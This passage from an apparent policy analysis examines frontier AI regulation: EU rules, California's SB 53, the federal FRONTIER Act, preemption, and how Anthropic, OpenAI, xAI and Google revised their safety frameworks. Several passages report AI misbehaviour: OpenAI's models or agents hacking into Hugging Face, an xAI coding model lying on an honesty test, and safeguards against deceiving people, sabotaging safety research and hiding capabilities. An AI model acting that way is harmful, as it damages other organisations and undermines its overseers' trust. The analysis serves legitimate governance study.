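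The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that these models include any trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, explains how developers can meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

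A company that signs the safety chapter first works out which systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The company defines levels of risk, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and explains why it considers a given level acceptable. It then tests the model and, allowing a margin for error, decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under the code, it may continue developing or selling the model only if they are.

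The developer still writes the thresholds, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can test the model itself, require stronger safeguards, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

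The second developer in the earlier example might therefore follow its lax framework fully and still break European law, because the Act requires it to mitigate the risk as well as keep its promises. The possible fine is also much larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

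ARI could fairly reply that words like "acceptable" and "adequate" mean little until somebody decides that a developer has fallen short, and that by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. If the Commission accepts any threshold that a developer has explained carefully, the European rule will work much like California's. The clearest evidence of a higher floor would be the Commission making a developer tighten its threshold or delay a model.

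### Certificates, registered auditors and a White House promise

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on outside verifiers. One was AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her 2025 draft required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and follow rules meant to keep them independent of the companies they audit. It also created a state channel for reporting auditors' misconduct. The draft did not specify how safe a model must be.

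Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let a developer ask a state-approved private body to certify that the developer had reduced its model's risks to an acceptable level, which is an adequacy audit. The developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if somebody sued it over an injury or damaged property.

A defence like that could draw developers into a voluntary scheme, since a single lawsuit might cost far more than an audit. It could also create a ceiling on safety practice. If every approved certificate gives the same protection, developers have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, as European fuel suppliers did with biofuels, and no reason to exceed its requirements. ARI argues that compliance with a federal system should bring no immunity or presumption against liability. But without any legal benefit, a certificate's value depends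 entirely on how much weight customers, insurers and juries give it, and developers may not bother to get one.

Virginia has been more cautious. DLA Piper reports that the state passed a law directing officials to study whether such verification would work, without requiring any developer to use it.

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to AP, it is a voluntary promise of self-policing. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. These commitments go beyond what the law requires in most of the United States, but no court can enforce them, so they don't raise the legal minimum. The accord could still matter if the auditors publish their findings or if legislators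 later turn the promise into law.

### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them at least once a year.

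The bill would require every "large" developer to have a compliance audit each year. It defines a large developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially followed its framework, and the company would publish the report with redactions. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result.

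A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need an adequacy audit. It would hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safeguards were good enough and to report at least every six months. A model would pass if its anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

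The result of this test depends heavily on the estimates. Suppose a hypothetical model should bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The test also permits more danger in a more useful model, even when the people who benefit are not the ones at risk.

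If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend changes. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would have another week to say whether that was enough. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to hire a verifier or misleading the government. But the bill sets no fine for having inadequate safeguards. A company could describe a weak response, receive a critical opinion, send it to the Under Secretary and continue as before.

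This freedom has two limits. First, the Under Secretary's regulations on verifiers must cover when corrective action is mandatory, which could give the recommendations more force, although the bill does not explain how. Second, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

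ARI's complaint therefore also applies to much of the bill. Its strongest powers are for emergencies, and a model can have inadequate safeguards for a long time before anyone can show that a disaster is imminent. Still, no state law requires anyone to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and public criticism from a licensed verifier would be useful to regulators and to lawyers suing the developer.

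The Under Secretary could strengthen or weaken the requirements for frameworks, because the bill calls for updating them as appropriate and does not prohibit weaker ones. The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer calculations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The emergency power would also replace improvised federal action. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back another model. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure. Developers would gain a right to a hearing and judicial review, but a future president would have fewer ways to act quickly.

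### From a three-year freeze to a federal ceiling

The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft's most contested provision would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but still let them regulate how people used the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said the provision would have affected laws such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

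The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act covered fewer subjects and dropped the three-year limit, so its ceiling preemption had no end date. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state law the section was aimed at.

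States would have kept their general laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their protections for children. State attorneys general could also have sued developers for violating the federal law. But states could not have required a monthly audit or an incident report within a day.

The word "new" might have meant duties that states adopted after the federal law, or any duty that the federal law did not already contain. Trahan's office evidently intended it to cover existing laws, but a developer and a state could have spent years arguing over it. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had already objected to the draft's wording. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court".

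Section 9 would also have protected every company that builds an AI model from state rules in these areas, but the bill would have required only large frontier developers to have a federal framework. Consider a company with revenue of $600 million a year that has spent $800 million on AI development in three years and trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. California requires it to publish and follow a framework. The federal bill would not have required one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and it would have stopped California from requiring one. The company would still have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the federal government about serious incidents.

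The bill could also have left a gap between state and federal rules, because its clause overriding state laws had no delayed start, while developers would have had a year after it became law to publish their federal frameworks. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supported the bill, but in a statement on the website Capitol Releases it asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

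### The November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that more protective state laws would survive, while weaker ones would be overridden. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

If the July bill's other requirements stayed the same, the change would make little immediate difference to most large developers. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days and about the same as New York's. It requires a compliance audit every year, about as often as Illinois will. The main benefit to states would be the one Buzbee saw in federal floors, the freedom to set stricter rules later if Congress was slow to address a new danger.

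A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question but doesn't answer it. Suppose a state requires audits every three months but lets any consultant carry them out, while federal law requires audits twice a year by a licensed verifier. The state's audits are more frequent but perhaps less reliable. If Congress doesn't name an official to decide, a court will have to, and developers won't know beforehand which rule applies. Congress could avoid much of this problem by specifying that individual requirements, such as deadlines, be compared instead of whole laws.

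### The industry's case for one rule

The most prominent advocate of a single national rule is Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he argues that companies operating across the country need consistent rules, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. He says states might define the same product differently, and he points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so.

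Rules that contradict each other are a serious problem because a developer cannot follow both, but rules that differ only in strictness are easier to deal with. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline. It can also publish one framework that covers all three states' requirements. Schruers' age-check example has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, since even the July version left child protection to the states. Small businesses have little to fear from frontier laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

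CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, because he expected businesses to adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, but the FRONTIER Act would affect only the few that deal with catastrophic risk, so most of the supposed savings would not follow from it.

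The sponsors made a better argument in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported uniform safety rules in place of "a fifty-state patchwork". A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and a federal agency could pay for technical expertise and handle secret information that most states cannot. An Illinois law also does not improve verifiers elsewhere. These are strong reasons to have a national law, but weaker reasons to prevent states from asking for more.

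### The states' reply

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that states were "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments gave Congress examples to use. The history of the audit requirement supports him. California and New York rejected it, Illinois adopted it, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act borrowed heavily from the three states' laws. If Congress had imposed a ceiling in 2025, when only disclosure had enough support, it might have had no state audit law to copy.

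Fiefia also criticized the three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit came from the June draft, and the permanent clause in the July bill should have worried him more. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and the FRONTIER Act mainly covers those risks. He may disagree with its sponsors less than it seems, although his own Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

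Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. Ordinary legal principles could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. This would give companies most of the consistency they want, because states would have less reason to add their own duties. ARI similarly would allow narrow preemption only in exchange for mandatory federal standards that government sets and enforces.

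### Federal pressure without a federal law

Congress has so far refused to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding.

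Withholding money in this way resembles Mato Grosso's treatment of the soy traders. A US state can keep its stricter law, but it loses money by doing so. It is harder to say whether the pressure works, because several things happened at once. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original. But Illinois passed its frontier law, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over CCIA's objections.

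Colorado's retreat also shows that a state can back away from its own legal minimum without preemption. Its law mainly covered automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, not catastrophic risk, so the retreat is weak evidence of what would happen to SB 53. New York and California have larger economies and more influence over developers, and a governor there may be less willing to back down over broadband grants.

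### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one step after the bill's introduction, its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena reported that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trahan was still reworking the bill, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

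The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, which makes floor preemption more likely to pass the House than it was in July. In the Senate, supporters normally need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could also veto the bill, since the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws, and Democrats would be about 30 votes short of the two-thirds House majority needed to overrule him.

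## What AI companies have done above the legal minimum since the laws took effect

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a voluntary safety framework before any law required one, and later added a compliance framework for regulators. The compliance frameworks list more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones, but they are vaguer about what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Two companies, four documents

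Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic kept its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) still bases its management of severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law, on its older Preparedness Framework.

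Anthropic has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in addition to the document SB 53 requires. Anthropic says the policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the July 2026 version of the policy is about dangers on the scale of threats to human existence.

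Gallagher is harsher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. She calls Anthropic's arrangement a "dual-track system" in which nobody can enforce the detailed promises and the enforceable ones are too vague to matter.

| Document | Risks covered | Thresholds | When the company must hold back a model | Outside review |
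|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Tiers of capability | No binding measures attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher | None in Anthropic's public summary |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Four capability thresholds | If Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | Required in narrow cases, or if the company's trustees ask |
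| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | If the remaining risk exceeds an "acceptable" level | Optional |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical | Before release at High, and during development at Critical, until safeguards are sufficient | Optional |

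OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks each cover risks that are missing from the company's current voluntary framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its compliance framework includes harmful manipulation because the European code requires it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, along with its references to cyberattacks. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in that policy, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing. Anthropic's compliance framework, published two months earlier, covers all three.

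This is some evidence that a legal minimum can lead companies to address more in public. On manipulation, however, OpenAI has added little beyond the heading. It sets no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

The law may also have made it easier for Anthropic to drop nuclear and radiological risks from its voluntary policy. The company says it wants to keep that policy focused on its main concerns and deal with other legal requirements elsewhere. Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, suggest another reason, that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks from AI to be catastrophic. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy itself.

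OpenAI's two documents differ less in their thresholds than in what they require when a model reaches one. For biological weapons, the upper two tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, match the High and Critical levels of the voluntary Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model reaches the lower of these once it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The Preparedness Framework then requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before release. The Frontier Governance Framework ties no particular safeguard to any tier. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which it does not define. The promise still has some value, because it applies whatever OpenAI's competitors do, and Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer contains one like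 it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did.

Anthropic's reason was competition. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher quotes a second reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He said the old thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed one could have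 forced a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund found that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters against weapons-related requests and controls against theft of the model.

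Anthropic's plans for more capable models became weaker. The company had committed to future security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but it now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

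If Anthropic's account is true, it gave up a practice stricter than the legal minimum because of pressure from competitors, not because of SB 53. The law didn't relieve that pressure, because it doesn't require any developer to pause.

SB 53 gave Anthropic little reason to drop the promise. A sceptic could answer that a company will naturally prefer to blame its rivals, and that the separate compliance framework let Anthropic drop the promise without changing anything the state could enforce. But the law would also have let Anthropic drop the promise from a compliance framework, as long as it published its reasons.

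How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would, and came to think an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. But they thought a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report admitting that the risk is high would attract much less attention if the company released the model anyway. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

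### What the companies added

In the same rewrite, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from its public models and some internal ones, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. They add that much of the information resembles what SB 53 and the European code already require companies to give regulators. Anthropic goes beyond the law mainly by publishing it.

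Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are clearly better and cost no more. This could raise safeguards slightly across companies, since one developer's improvement would put pressure on Anthropic to follow. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, and it can match only what its competitors disclose.

Anthropic now hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it has followed its own procedures. California does not require this compliance audit. Anthropic must also commission an outside review of the risk assessment itself, but only if its trustees ask for one or if it has heavily redacted a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

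That threshold is very high. It is crossed only if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress doubles its usual pace for reasons that probably include automation. If a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, double the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in one year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without automatically triggering an outside review.

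Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewer. In July it promised to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance as before, but it also promised to disclose every redaction.

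A change in May is harder to classify. The threshold for new biological weapons used to apply to models that could significantly help an attacker cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. It now covers disasters comparable to COVID-19, which makes it stricter, but it applies only to models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes it looser.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. No state law requires this. The arrangement's value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission.

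Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked for stricter laws. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers show how they had reduced catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act. After its models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security.

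These requests are evidence against the fear that large companies will always defend a low legal minimum. But companies give up little by making such requests until they become law, and OpenAI asked for a rule on a problem it already had to fix. Like DuPont with CFCs, it may gain from a rule that imposes the same expense on its competitors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company did this as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

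Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities once it reached High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released such a model without them.

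OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already been the world's best at completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

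The complaint shows that SB 53 is easy to comply with, but that a breach can still be hard to prove. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But the state would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised, in wording that OpenAI itself wrote. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before the model is on sale.

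California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the complaint seems to have followed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly applied the same safeguards to models it used internally on a large scale.

In August a group of state Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had used unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the attorney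 general called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and asked the court to make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Because the suit is about the July attack, the court may never decide what OpenAI owed the public in February.

### The incentive to promise less

About three and a half months after the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its official document under SB 53. The framework contains no equivalent of the disputed safeguard. If the same dispute arose over a new model, the state would have to rely on OpenAI's general promise to keep risks acceptable. Any company in OpenAI's position would have had a reason to write the new document cautiously, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI was avoiding liability, because it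 also had to prepare for European enforcement from August.

Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and wants an outside laboratory to test each one first, but expects to miss two of the tests because of launch deadlines. If its compliance framework promises a test for every model, it will break that promise twice and could owe California up to $2 million. If the framework promises outside tests "where appropriate", the developer can run the same ten tests without breaking a promise. It can also keep the words "every model" in its voluntary framework, where they still impress customers and employees.

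The developer tests ten models in each case, so its practice has not become worse. But the state can no longer penalise it for the two missed tests. The developer could also cut the number to six the following year if money is short, and still comply.

Such a law can also discourage caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure it was, and that choice led to the complaint. A developer that learns from this might wait for firmer proof before admitting a model is dangerous. Karnofsky felt a similar pressure under a purely voluntary policy, and the threat of a lawsuit could only add to it.

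Gallagher thinks a $1 million fine is too small to matter to a company that investors valued at $730 billion. If she is right, the fine is also too small to explain why a company would rewrite its promises. Avoiding an investigation, or an official finding that the company had lied, is probably a stronger motive than avoiding the fine.

A company that moves a strict promise to a voluntary document still faces some legal risk. California's suit challenges OpenAI's safety promises under general laws against deceptive business practices, which apply whether or not a promise appears in a compliance framework. If the state wins, companies may take more care to keep their voluntary promises, or make fewer of them.

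### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined voluntary frameworks that twelve companies wrote before any of these laws took effect, and found that most used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, was an exception. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records two numerical limits in its framework. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These limits are easy for outsiders to check. A week after publishing the framework in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not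 apply to a model designed for coding. Its precise promise exposed it to a criticism that a vaguer company would have escaped, and this happened before SB 53 could punish anybody.

Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of the twelve to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. Google promises to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, Google said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. If it did, its testing was better than its disclosure. Gallagher suspects that users had a new model for a week before Google published a safety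 document for it.

Meta's framework covers fewer risks but describes them more concretely, with scenarios such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Neither Meta's framework nor xAI's provides for internal or external audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

### Scores from before the law

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that met the highest standard on every criterion would score 100 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver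 10 and Cohere 8.

The researchers then combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. An imaginary company that copied the practices behind those scores would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap was largest in governance, where the combined score was 75 per cent and the median 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

A simple legal requirement could therefore raise most frameworks a long way without adding anything new. But the scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document scores badly, and one that makes promises it will not keep scores well. The scores also depend on the criteria chosen, since a different rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta just 5 per cent.

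The researchers rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which still contained the promise to pause. They left out the compliance framework because they found it less comprehensive. Scoring both companies' 2026 documents by the same method would show whether the text had become weaker, but not why.

### Several causes in one year

SB 53 took effect in the same year that competition between developers intensified, models became much more capable, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Any of these could have led a company to change its framework. Every leading American developer was subject to all of them, including SB 53, so there is no similar company exempt from the law to use as a comparison.

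Some companies also weakened their promises before the law existed. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework in August, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. These changes may have had causes other than the law, or the companies may have expected legislation and lowered their standards in advance, as some of the economic models predict.

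Two smaller developers, Magic and Cohere, offer a partial comparison. They have voluntary frameworks but probably fall below California's revenue threshold, so SB 53 gives them much less reason to avoid strict promises. If they weakened their frameworks in 2026 as much as Anthropic did, competition would be the more likely cause. If only the companies subject to the law moved their strict promises into voluntary documents, that would point to liability. But two small companies with much less capable models could not settle the question. Internal records of why the lawyers at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted two documents would be better evidence, and California's lawsuit may bring some of OpenAI's records into court.

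## How far the commodity evidence carries over to frontier AI

Timber, soy and organic food have longer records than AI regulation, but they differ from frontier AI in ways that change what a legal floor does. The evidence from these commodities is most useful on how auditors behave and how governments discourage stricter promises, and least useful on what buyers will pay for and how long anyone can wait for a floor to rise.

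### A handful of developers

Thousands of loggers, sawmills and woodlot owners supply the timber trade. Frontier models appear to come from a few firms, mostly American, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE. A regulator could inspect every one of these firms each year, whereas European authorities need to check only a small share of timber importers. A floor should therefore be easier to enforce well in AI than in timber, at least for now, though CERRE thinks competition could spread power over AI more widely in time.

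The floor also matters more in AI. A certified logging company protects its own forest even if its neighbours clear theirs, but an AI developer that holds back a dangerous model achieves much less if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. They argue that when one company adopts weaker conditions for acting on a danger, others come under pressure to do the same.

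A common minimum relieves that pressure only if it covers every developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the EU's Code of Practice. The small number of companies is also a political problem, because legislators have few other sources of advice on what is feasible.

### Customers who are not the victims

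The simplest way a legal minimum could cap practice in timber was by weakening demand from retailers who had bought certified wood mainly to avoid illegal wood. In AI, there is little visible price premium for safety that a legal minimum could erode. A bank that licenses a chatbot gains almost nothing from better safeguards against biological weapons, since the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers. The studies of European timber purchasing are therefore a poor guide to AI.

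The lack of a premium removes one cause of displacement, but it also gives developers less reason to exceed the floor. Pulp mills were in a similar position, but complaints from neighbours, who could see and smell the mills, gave them another reason to exceed it. Nobody outside an AI company can see whether its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues predict that audits will help by letting customers, insurers and governments favour developers that pass. They admit that these incentives won't reach every company. Safe Superintelligence, for example, puts little emphasis on releasing products.

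Courts may put some of the pressure on AI developers that customers put on producers in other trades. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers have adopted a safeguard, a developer that leaves it out becomes easier to sue. Voluntary practice could then lead the remaining developers to adopt the safeguard without a new statute. This effect would weaken if a law let developers defend themselves by showing that they had met the legal minimum.

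### A law that began as company policy

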